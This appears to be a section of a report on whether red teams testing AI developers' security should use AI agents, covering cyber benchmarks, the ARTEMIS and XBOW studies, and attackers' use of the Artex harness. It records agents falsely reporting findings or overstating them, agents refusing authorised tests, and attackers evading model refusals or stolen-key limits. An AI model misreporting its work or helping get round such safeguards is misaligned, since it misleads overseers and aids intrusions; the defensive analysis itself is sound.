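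The test is weak evidence about a developer's best-protected systems, because updates exist for most flaws of this age and control of one server is only the start of an attack on the weights. It is better evidence about machines that nobody has remembered to update. Three full-length attempts on each of the 300 servers would take at most 600 hours of agent time, which 50 agents running in parallel could finish in 12 hours. Four human testers on a three-week job have about 480 working hours between them, and they need most of those for other work.

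The models in this test are now at least a year old, so current ones would probably do better. Luo and colleagues found that the leading models failed mainly because they had inadequate tools or used their tools clumsily, rather than because they reasoned poorly. If so, a red team might gain as much from improving its harness as from buying access to a slightly better model.

### GPT-6 Cyber's scores

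In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra adapted for security work, to approved customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding exploitable weaknesses that stays within the scope its users set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives the main figures, which measure separate skills.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Cyber | Earlier OpenAI model |
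|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Exploit a weakness that the test specifies | 48.5% | 32.1% (GPT-5.6 Cyber) |
| Linux weaknesses | Turn weaknesses it has reproduced into working attacks | 948 of 1,724 | 166 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Firefox | Find weaknesses nobody has reported | 81 that Mozilla rated high-severity | No comparison |

ExploitGym and the Linux test both measure how well a model can exploit known weaknesses. A red team with this ability can prove that an attacker could use a weakness, whereas a scanner only lists possible problems. The model produced working attacks for 55 per cent of the Linux weaknesses it had reproduced, more than five times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol produced with the same research harness. The Firefox result measures how well the model finds weaknesses, which is relevant to the search for unknown weaknesses that RAND requires at SL5. None of the three results shows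 whether the model can move through a defended network or avoid detection while doing so.

Tests of separate skills also help to explain the jump at Zero Energy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities, reports results from challenges on real software and hardware. Success on the easy challenges rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15 to 30 per cent on the medium challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the challenges rated above hard.

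The model that took over Zero Energy in every completed run still failed most of Irregular's hard challenges, while the model that never took it over could solve some of them. A likely reason is that small improvements at each step compound over a whole attack, so a somewhat better model can go from almost never finishing to almost always finishing. This means that a developer whose AI-equipped red team failed last year could be wrongly reassured, because this year's team may complete the whole attack even if each of its skills has improved only moderately.

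### People with and without AI

All these tests measure models working alone, but a developer hiring a red team wants to know how much AI would improve its testers' performance. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. The most direct evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigns professional testers to attack the same network with or without AI, but few trials come close to this design. In March 2026, *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) still called it unclear how much AI assistance improves people's performance on security tasks.

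*Beyond Automation* (2026) uses the study design best suited to this question. The researchers recruited 40 people, paired them mainly by penetration testing experience, and randomly chose one person in each pair to be allowed AI while the other worked without it. This addresses the usual objection that people who choose to use AI may already be better testers. The AI was Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused requests during authorised testing.

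However, the trial has only 20 people in each group, so it could easily miss a useful but moderate improvement. If 30 per cent of the people without AI succeeded at a task, about 73 per cent of those with it would have to succeed for the trial to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, leaving aside what the matching adds. The trial also can't measure how much people would gain from a much stronger model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards.

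When the agent in *Beyond Automation* worked alone, it failed to get a foothold on any internal machine. Differences between the tests may explain why this looks like the opposite of the Zero Energy result. They used different models and networks, and AISI's configuration error let the Astra models skip the work of getting past the outer machines. Both results are consistent with people helping to find the way in and AI doing much of the work afterwards. A red team with a weaker model may still need skilled people to get inside at all.

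The larger trial by Aguirre and colleagues is weak evidence against giving testers current agents, because it tested 2025 chatbots. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice learning to solve hacking challenges with an AI agent. It found signs that the agent made cybersecurity easier to get into, but this is almost no evidence about professionals.

Competitions offer more data but weaker comparisons. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied people who solved challenges with AI at an in-person event. Participants who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI achieved competitive scores, while those with moderate hacking experience who were new to AI solved few challenges. Expertise wasn't assigned at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. The contest that Mitchell described seemed to favour experienced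 hackers, since less skilled teams did worse with AI. Both findings can be true if hacking skill and skill with AI each matter. In that case, a good tester who first receives a powerful model when a job starts may get little out of it.

At the same event, many teams planned to work with the AI step by step but handed it whole tasks as time ran short. That may be a sensible way to win a competition, but if a red team did the same on a three-week test of an AI developer, the client would be paying for expert judgement and might get mostly the agent's unsupervised work.

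## What have AI testing agents achieved on real networks?

Since 2025, researchers and companies have run AI testing agents on networks and websites that people rely on, as well as on simulated networks. Unlike simulations, real networks have users whose work a test could disrupt, and they can have old equipment that everyone has forgotten. The results are less clear-cut than those from cyber ranges. Most are counts of the weaknesses an agent found, and few show whether the agent reached anything an attacker would want.

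### How a testing agent works

An AI testing agent consists of one or more language models and a harness. A well-documented example is ARTEMIS, built by researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the AI security company Gray Swan. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*.

In ARTEMIS, a lead agent receives the goal and the list of permitted addresses, writes a to-do list and assigns tasks to helper agents. When a scan finds something promising, the lead agent starts a helper to investigate it while the others continue. ARTEMIS ran up to eight helpers at once and nearly three on average. Because a model can only take in a limited amount of text, the harness periodically summarises progress, clears everything else and starts a new session from the summary. This allowed ARTEMIS to work for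 16 hours.

Before a person sees a report, a checking step determines whether it describes a real weakness in a permitted target and whether the agent has already reported it. The step then tries to reproduce the result. If that fails, the report goes back to the lead agent with an explanation.

XBOW, the penetration testing company, has a similar step, in which some checks use a language model and others are ordinary programs that test whether the claimed effect happened. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at XBOW, prefers the ordinary programs. In a conference talk, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025), he argued that agents still make false reports when they can run commands to confirm their findings. A model that misread a result once may well misread it again. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes him on the "lots of good reasons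 not to trust language models" that report a weakness.

A person sets the limits, watches the agent and can stop it. During the ARTEMIS runs, a researcher watched at all times and could end the agent's process, shut down its machine or cut its network connection. A member of the university's IT staff also watched the network. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) describes the agent as working "without human oversight", but it would be more accurate to say that nobody steered it. In ordinary work, people usually do steer the AI. *Beyond Automation* includes a survey of 159 people, nearly all apparently in China, who used AI in penetration testing. About 87 per cent said it still needed some human intervention, and 75 per cent said they checked its output substantially before acting on it.

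### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

The test took place on Stanford's computer science networks, which have about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets (sections of a network). Five were reachable only through the university's private connection. The researchers did not add weaknesses. All testers had an ordinary student's permissions and worked from the same kind of machine. The ten professionals received $2,000 each and could actively work for up to ten hours over four days. ARTEMIS ran longer, but the researchers counted only its first ten hours.

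Each valid finding earned points for how hard the weakness was to detect and how hard it was to exploit, both rated from 1 to 10, and for its severity. A critical weakness added 8 points, a high one 5, a medium one 3, a low one 2 and an informational one 1. If testers confirmed a weakness without exploiting it, they lost a fifth of its exploitation rating instead of gaining the full rating. For example, a critical weakness rated 2 for detection and 8 for exploitation was worth 18 points to someone who exploited it and 8.4 to someone who only confirmed it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding difficulty departs from normal practice, in which testers go for whatever is easiest to exploit. The score is a better measure of skill than of what a client would want to know.

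Two versions of ARTEMIS took part, one using models from several companies and the other using only OpenAI's GPT-5. The table shows some of the 15 testers that scored.

| Rank | Tester | Reports | Valid | Severity score | Complexity score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
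| 4 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The second place of ARTEMIS's mixed version doesn't depend much on the unusual scoring rule. It would also have come second on severity alone, and third on complexity or on the number of valid findings. But one more critical finding would have put the third-placed professional ahead of it, and each version of ARTEMIS had only one scored run. The winner had studied the network from outside before receiving a test machine.

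The six existing agents did much worse. Two refused the task, one stalled early, and the other three finished in under two hours. The harness made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five of the professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's Codex and none in CyAgent, a research harness. But on a standard set of capture-the-flag puzzles, it did about equally well in ARTEMIS and CyAgent (49 and 46 per cent). A red team would have had almost no reason to prefer ARTEMIS if it had chosen its harness by puzzle scores.

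The study's best-known finding is that "certain ARTEMIS variants" cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, and nearly half its reports were rejected. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. Neither version's cost includes the researcher who watched it work. Paying a professional $60 an hour to do that would raise the costs to $78 and $119 an hour, though one person might be able to watch several agents.

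Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page designed for use with a mouse. ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, reported minor faults on the same device and moved on. Text commands were sometimes an advantage. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into an older management server whose web page would not load in the professionals' browsers. None of the professionals got into that server, although six got into one with a modern web page. ARTEMIS also followed up leads that people forgot. For example, one of the strongest professionals made a note to return to a vulnerable server but never did.

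To find out why ARTEMIS had missed some weaknesses, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four that people had found. The hints ranged from detailed ones to just the machine's address. The agent found each weakness at least once, but succeeded in only 8 of 20 attempts. They concluded that it could carry out the attacks but often didn't recognise what to look for. If so, a red team would get more from an agent by having an experienced tester suggest where to look.

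The researchers admit three main weaknesses. Ten hours is short, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The samples were too small for statistical tests. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. A possible fourth weakness is that the agent may have benefited from lessons learned on the same network. According to an appendix, the team designed a second version of the harness after comparing ARTEMIS's work with that of a strong human participant.

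### What newer models change

The models in ARTEMIS date from 2025, and newer models miss fewer weaknesses. XBOW (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 on its own benchmark of weaknesses in websites. Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer than Opus without access to the sites' source code, and 55 per cent fewer when both models could read it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is considered on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer still, took over a hardened cyber range every time.

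Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the evidence on AI and software flaws and found that by October 2025 agents could discover and confirm flaws in real software without human help, and that open-weight models could do the same within months. The review covers work up to proof that a flaw is real, but not what an intruder does next.

There is less evidence that models have become better at judging how much a weakness matters. In XBOW's internal tests, reported by Axios, Mythos was weaker at validating exploits than at finding flaws in code, and it sometimes overstated the practical importance of what it found. If the Stanford comparison were rerun with 2026 models, the agent would probably rank higher, but I expect people would still be useful for deciding which of its findings matter.

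### Commercial agents on live targets

In a bug-bounty programme, an organisation pays outsiders who report flaws in its systems. These programmes offer some of the best evidence about commercial agents, because the organisation receiving a report decides whether it is valid. In 2025 XBOW's agent ranked first in the US on HackerOne, a large bug-bounty platform, and XBOW (2025) reports that the agent later led the global rankings.

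XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of about 1,060 reports. Programme owners had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303. They or XBOW had marked 208 reports as duplicates, 209 as informative and 36 as not applicable, and most of the rest were awaiting a decision. So owners accepted about half of the 886 reports with a decision as new and valid, while 4 per cent were not applicable. The share that described real flaws lies between about half and 96 per cent, since duplicates usually describe real flaws that someone else reported first, and some programmes' policies excluded certain kinds of flaw. XBOW also claims in the post that programme owners confirmed every submission, but its own figures contradict this.

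XBOW's security staff reviewed every report before sending it, so these figures reflect the work of both the agent and its human reviewers. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, the company's founder, Oege de Moor, put the agent's rate of false reports at 0 to 10 per cent, depending on the type of flaw. He also said that the bounties did not cover the cost of running the agent.

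Owners rated about a third of XBOW's recent findings high or critical and most of the others medium. HackerOne's co-founder, Michiel Prins, told CyberScoop that such tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. He thought they struggled with flaws in how a business process works, because finding one requires understanding what the process is for. De Moor disputed the view that XBOW found only simple flaws. Bug-bounty records count findings rather than goals reached, so they don't show how far such an agent would get inside a company.

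The US National Security Agency (NSA) uses NodeZero, Horizon3.ai's testing product, to offer free tests to small defence contractors. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025) reports an NSA official's account of the first 200 companies, where the tests found 50,000 weaknesses and the companies fixed about 70 per cent of them. At one research company, NodeZero took five minutes to reach more than three million files, including some about nuclear-powered submarines. A thief would want similar access at an AI developer. This account comes from Horizon3.ai's client.

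Horizon3.ai's own figures also measure goals reached. NodeZero's median time to take full control of a company's Windows network was 13 minutes, usually in five to seven steps, and its fastest was 77 seconds. These times don't show how often NodeZero takes control. The NSA official described many of the contractors as having few IT staff and little awareness of good security practice, so an AI developer should be a harder target. In August 2025, the company and the NSA were still exploring how AI agents could extend the programme, so the early results may reflect conventional automation more than language models.

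The programme has since grown to more than 700 companies and 23,000 tests, according to Horizon3.ai's white paper *NodeZero Federal* (2026). By May 2026, NodeZero had exploited about 126,000 weaknesses, and participants had fixed about 55,000 of them. The paper also claims that the tests avoided $696 million in costs, but this assumes that a person would need twelve hours to do what NodeZero does in one.

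### False reports and missed weaknesses

A false report wastes the time of whoever investigates it. At Stanford, reviewers accepted 69 of the professionals' 71 reports (97 per cent), compared with 15 of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS (68 per cent). In one case, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in to a device that had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

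Giving people AI may increase reviewers' work mostly by increasing the number of reports. In the trial in *Beyond Automation*, reviewers assessed 411 claimed findings from the 20 people with AI and 139 from the 20 without it. They rejected about 26 per cent of the claims from people with AI, and the published totals imply a rate of about 19 per cent for the others. Some of the rejected claims were repeats or consequences of other findings, not errors.

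The quality of AI-generated bug reports can change quickly, as open-source projects have found. In early 2026 the maintainers of cURL, a widely used networking tool, ended their bug bounty because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) says the reports then improved so much that the maintainers were spending hours a day on good ones. *MobileCybench* (2026) cites a 334 per cent rise in Bugcrowd's queue of unchecked reports over three weeks, and Mozilla's statement that 271 flaws found by Mythos included "almost no false positives". An AI developer should therefore ask a testing company for the false-report rate of its current agent, including its checking step, rather than rely on a figure from 2025.

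Missed weaknesses affect the value of a clean report more than false alarms do, and they are much harder to count. Lbath and colleagues measured how many reported flaws were real partly because nobody knows how many flaws a system misses in real software. The Stanford results give a rough upper limit on the share of weaknesses a professional finds. The ten professionals found 49 different weaknesses between them, and each found about seven on average. So a typical professional found at most 14 per cent of the weaknesses on the network in ten hours, and less if all ten missed some. Most of the 49 were found by only one or two people.

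That 14 per cent suggests that a short test by one person, or one run of an agent, is poor evidence that a large network has no serious weaknesses. It is not the chance of finding a route to a valuable target, because many weaknesses open no such route and several may open the same one.

### Are agents broad but shallow?

XBOW's record fits the common view that agents find many weaknesses in many places. The Stanford results don't fit this view very well, nor the related view that agents seldom use weaknesses to get far into a network. Two professionals had more valid findings than the better version of ARTEMIS, whose findings had an average complexity score of 4.6, compared with 3.9 for the professionals. However, the best professionals were more likely to use one weakness to get further in, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on.

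In *Beyond Automation*, an AI agent working alone made 22 valid findings but didn't get into any internal machines. People with AI averaged 15.3 valid findings, and people without it averaged 5.6. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI got into at least one internal machine, compared with 3 of the 20 without. Although the trial was small, chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about three times in a thousand.

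The agent seems to have failed because it kept exploring the wrong application, one that was exposed to the outside. One participant's AI also got stuck on that application until the participant told it to go back to another one, through which it got into the internal network. Twelve of the 13 people who got in with AI used that second application. This suggests that the agent's problem was more in choosing between leads than in pursuing one in depth, although it had only one run and used a fairly cheap model.

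More capable models can get deep into a network without such help, at least when nobody is defending it, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's range. NodeZero's chains of five to seven steps are also evidence that automated testing isn't always shallow. "Broad but shallow" therefore fairly describes some agents on some tasks, but a developer shouldn't assume it will describe the next model.

People without AI made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, including ten rated high and one critical. One of them also had the highest individual score in the trial. Two of the three who got into the internal network used a route that no one with AI exploited. If every member of a red team relies on the same model, they may all overlook the same routes, so it could be worth having one tester start without AI or use a different model.

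### Stealth against alert defenders

The largest gap in this evidence is whether agents can avoid detection. Stanford's IT staff let suspicious actions through, so the study can't show when the university's defences would have stopped ARTEMIS or the professionals. XBOW's targets had invited people to look for flaws. Horizon3.ai's published totals include no detection rates, and the trial in *Beyond Automation* took place on an isolated network. The cyber ranges AISI used had no active defenders.

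The agents' speed and breadth could make them easier to catch. Eight helpers probing different machines at once will probably set off more alerts than one careful person. An operator could tell the agent to work slowly and use fewer helpers, but it would then lose some of both advantages, and nobody has measured how much. Even Horizon3.ai, which sells automated tests, warns on its *Industry Intelligence* page that the number of findings shows "what a tool reported, not what your organization can withstand", and recommends measuring how defenders respond.

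A convincing test would have agents and human teams separately attack the same network several times, while its security staff defend it without advance warning. An AI developer could start by recording, in its next red-team exercise, whether a person or an agent carried out each step, whether the step set off an alert, and how long the security staff took to act.

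## What AI do real attackers use?

A red team can match attackers' AI only if someone has found out what the attackers use. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the 24 November 2026 post that reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, gives the clearest short description. The attackers ran their repurposed red-team harnesses on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin quotes the post. An API is the connection through which a customer's software uses a provider's model, and an illegal reseller sells access it has no right to sell. A red team could obtain the harnesses and the open models within a day.

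The NCSC added that the weaknesses were familiar and that the agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked. According to more of the post quoted in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attacker a foothold for agents or people to use later. To imitate these attackers, a red team mainly has to search for ordinary weaknesses very quickly and thoroughly. However, the NCSC can only describe attacks that someone noticed. An attacker who used AI to find a new flaw and exploited it quietly would be less likely to appear in its reports.

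### Artex and the models behind it

The NCSC named six harnesses and said that Artex was getting the most attention. A Chinese security engineer published Artex's source code in July 2026 for use in authorised testing. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and Artex's agents plan and carry out the steps with whatever model the user has connected. The developer removed the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version remain available, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026).

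Removing the code did little to stop Artex from spreading. In early November, *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) counted 1,465 machines with an Artex control page open to the internet. *FBI* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) cites a count of 8,427 such pages between 1 June and 24 November, 90 per cent of which first appeared after the developer removed the code. Some of the pages belong to researchers and red teams, and the counts miss any page behind a firewall, so neither number is a count of attackers.

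Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints an FBI alert of 13 November that describes which models attackers connect to Artex. Artex works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' copies that analysts examined, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. According to the FBI, this is because they are cheap and fairly capable and show no reluctance to do this kind of work.

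This makes the trial in *Beyond Automation* more relevant, because the AI that helped its participants get into internal machines was also a DeepSeek Flash model. If that result holds up, a red team without AI falls well short of even those attackers who have the most common model.

According to the alert, attacks on South Korean financial institutions also exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. After a compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, attackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed actors, according to Greig, so amateurs aren't Artex's only users.

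Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. These are the fastest cases, and the FBI doesn't give a typical time or say how many attempts failed. It notes that Artex generates a lot of conspicuous traffic but gives defenders little time to coordinate a response. Using the invented figure from the Zero Energy example, if defenders had a 10 per cent chance each hour of catching and removing an intruder, a three-hour attack would finish before they did so about 73 per cent of the time. So a red team that works at human speed for three weeks can test whether defenders notice an intruder, but not whether they would react within a few hours.

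### Attackers who don't pay for their AI

Some of the best evidence comes from decoys, machines that a company sets up to attract attackers and record what they do. Moses, Amazon's security chief, reports that between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoys captured requests from Artex agents, and that these requests included the agents' working memory. Greig reports that one operation stole credentials for AI models and used them to pay for the AI that searched for more credentials.

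An attacker who runs AI on other people's accounts is limited by how long the stolen keys work before their owners notice the bill, rather than by a budget. Comparisons based on list prices therefore underestimate how many attempts some poor attackers can make. Stolen and resold access also lets attackers use closed models, though presumably with the safeguards that the provider applies to the account. A key stolen from a security company with access to a less restricted model would be worth much more.

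Amazon's decoys also recorded an AI agent attempting an intrusion in 12.7 minutes with almost no human help, according to *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026). Attempts against AI systems rose by about 800 per cent in six months. Attempts on decoys are evidence of what attackers are looking for, but not of how often they succeed against real companies.

There is some evidence of successful attacks closer to AI developers. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) links nine incidents in October at "AI developer platforms" to a trend of attacks by AI agents. It also describes how Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, tried to use Artex to reach other companies through their software suppliers. McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, which sells cloud security, and they claim "explosive growth" in successful attacks without giving a rate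 that could be compared with attacks by people. Nothing in these accounts suggests that an agent has stolen a leading model's weights.

### The European Commission intrusion

The best-known case is an attack on the European Commission. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission detected the first signs on 22 October and confirmed the attack on 19 November. The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. Some digital tools were still offline almost a month after the attack, according to KSL's *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says*. A spokesperson said investigators had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

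The Commission called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but didn't name the tool. Politico reported that the EU's cyber security team had identified the tool as Artex. Neither account covers how much of the work the AI did or which model it used. The Commission also caused some of the disruption itself by taking several services offline as a precaution.

The October attack on the EU was the first that the EU had reported as involving an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). But the Commission had already disclosed two other incidents, in January and March 2026, and had not attributed either to AI, so the October attackers may not have needed AI to get in. The same uncertainty affects nearly all the evidence on real attacks, because investigators can sometimes tell that an attacker used AI but seldom whether the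 attack would have failed without it.

### From Claude Code to open models

Artex appeared about a year after the first detailed reports of AI agents breaking into networks. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to hack and extort organisations, possibly hitting at least 17 in a month. That November the company disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool for espionage against about thirty organisations. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) summarises the disclosure as saying that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at only a handful of decision points.

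The 10 to 20 per cent done by people could have mattered more than the rest if it included the few decisions that determined whether an attack made progress. In *Beyond Automation*, a single instruction from a person was enough to get a stuck AI working again.

In early 2026, a less capable attacker reached far more victims. Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026) reports that a Russian speaker used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Amazon, which discovered the campaign, believed that one person or a small group was responsible, and that a campaign of this scale would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team (The Hacker News, 2026).

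Amazon found that the attacker "largely failed" at anything beyond the most straightforward attacks and moved on when a target was better protected, as Carrier Management (2026) reports. In RAND's terms, AI gave an OC2 attacker something like the breadth of OC3 without the depth. Breadth is useful to an attacker who doesn't care which company they rob, but someone who wants a particular AI developer's weights can't move on to an easier target. This campaign is therefore only weak evidence of a threat to a well-defended developer.

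Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several criminal operations that relied on the ordinary commercial version of Claude Code for weeks at a time. It also lists ransomware groups among those using commercial models to carry out attacks. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 5 December the FBI extended its warning about Artex, an AI attack tool, to such tools in general. The FBI said hackers had been using them against governments, law enforcement and critical infrastructure since at least October. ThreatRoundup points out that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

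Part of the apparent shift from American closed models to Chinese open ones may reflect which misuse is easier to detect. Anthropic can see how customers use Claude, so it was able to discover and publish misuse in 2025, but nobody can monitor a model that an attacker runs on their own machine in the same way. The evidence on Artex has a different bias, because much of it comes from attackers who left a control page open to the internet or attacked a decoy. A red team that copies only these careless attackers would be imitating the easier opponents, since more careful ones may use different models.

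### How much skill attackers still need

The FBI says that Artex lets people with little technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. In 2026, security researchers at Cisco Talos reached a more cautious conclusion from records that AI tools had left on attackers' machines. Beginners could produce working malware, but it did little and they struggled to improve it. Skilled attackers built highly effective systems, and some assembled a steady supply of previously unknown flaws to report or sell.

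These accounts are compatible if a harness like Artex supplies some of the expertise that a beginner with a chatbot lacks. The Talos records mostly concern people who used AI to build tools, whereas Artex is a finished tool. Skill probably still matters once the obvious attacks fail, as it did for the attacker Amazon caught. The Record quotes a similar judgement from Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, who wrote that AI was making exploitation at scale more likely when "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" used it.

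For an AI developer, this means the most worrying attacker is a skilled one with AI. A junior tester with a cheap agent would imitate OC1 reasonably well. To imitate OC3, the developer needs experienced testers who are also skilled at using the agent.

### What the NCSC expected and what it has seen

The NCSC's forecasts allow a rough check on how fast the threat is developing. In 2025 the NCSC expected faster exploitation of known weaknesses, but thought the most significant development would probably be AI that helps people discover flaws and turn them into working attacks.

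*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 attacks had not yet risen in line with the record number of software fixes, and that experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation by 3 November, when the NCSC launched its annual review. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced the marked rise since September.

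The two statements may be about different things, which would explain why they seem contradictory. The first was about the large number of newly fixed software flaws. The second was about attacks on many kinds of familiar weaknesses, including careless settings and exposed passwords, which exist whether or not anyone has found a new flaw. Reporting delays could also explain some of the difference, since the Commission took four weeks to confirm its own attack. A developer should be wary of postponing an AI-equipped test just because nobody has reported the relevant kind of attack yet, since attackers may have been using the method for a month or more by the time reports appear.

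The NCSC's forecasts now extend to 2028, the last year covered by its assessment *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which draws on classified intelligence as well as public sources. In its annual review, the NCSC predicted that China and Russia would "routinely" use AI in their cyber operations by 2028. It also said it was "highly likely" that someone would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. The prediction about states looks cautious, since state-backed Chinese groups have already used both Anthropic's coding tool and Artex, although two or three known cases don't amount to routine use.

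On 1 December the NCSC called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. There is no public evidence that attackers have a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. The AI that attackers are known to use is therefore much weaker than the best existing AI, and a red team's results will depend heavily on which of the two it imitates.

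### What open-weight models give attackers

Open-weight models appeal to attackers partly because they refuse less. In September 2026 Scale AI, which sells tests of this kind, sent six models 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The requests covered eight kinds of attack capability (Oathout et al.). Another model graded the answers and counted an answer as a violation if it helped with an attack and was specific enough to act on.

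| Model | Share of requests with a violation | Number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| The leading open-weight model | 44% | About 814 |
| Every closed model | Under 16% | Fewer than 296 |
| The two best closed models | Under 1% | At most 18 |

The test measures how willing a model is to help, not how good it is at hacking. Each request was a single message, whereas attackers can argue, rephrase or divide up the work. The open-weight model's figure of 44 per cent is also for the version its developer released. Attackers who download the model and know how to retrain it can make it refuse less, so the figure is probably too low for them.

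The figures for closed models may be too reassuring. Across models and platforms, most of the attackers whose records Cisco Talos examined got models to comply without any sophisticated method. The sample probably overstates how often this works, because people who gave up after a refusal would have left fewer traces. But one attacker who met a refusal switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. As long as some capable model will do the work, a refusal delays an attacker for little longer than it takes to change models. A professional tester whose contract or employer permits only one model may not be able to switch.

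Developers of open-weight models can try to remove a model's ability to hack as well as its willingness. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. General skill at programming and reasoning may account for much of the rest, and a developer can't remove that without making the model worse at other tasks. Attackers might also be able to train some of the lost skill back in.

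Open-weight models may still have specific gaps. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, with the best Anthropic and OpenAI models of its time. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. That fits the NCSC's observation that attackers are using AI to work through known weaknesses very quickly. Assuming the gap still exists would be risky, since Kimi 2.5 came out in January 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is several versions newer.

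In June, MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reported that open models could soon have hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. If that gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, a model of its strength would become available for anyone to download sometime between March and June 2027. This forecast is rough because the gap may grow or shrink. But a developer that tests in December 2026 with only a DeepSeek Flash model would learn about today's typical attacker and perhaps very little about the one it will face next summer.

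### What each class of attacker has

To imitate criminals in December 2026, a red team needs at least a harness comparable to Artex, a current open-weight model that doesn't refuse the work, and enough computing power to run many agents for days. It is much less certain what a red team needs to imitate states. State-backed groups have used public tools, but they may also have better ones. A state might choose Artex because its many other users make an attack harder to trace.

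The table's "known" column covers documented cases. The other two columns are inferences from each class's money, skill and access. Matching real groups to RAND's classes also takes some guesswork, since a group that works for a state may have far fewer resources than OC4.

| Class | Known to use | Likely to have | Able to get |
|---|---|---|---|
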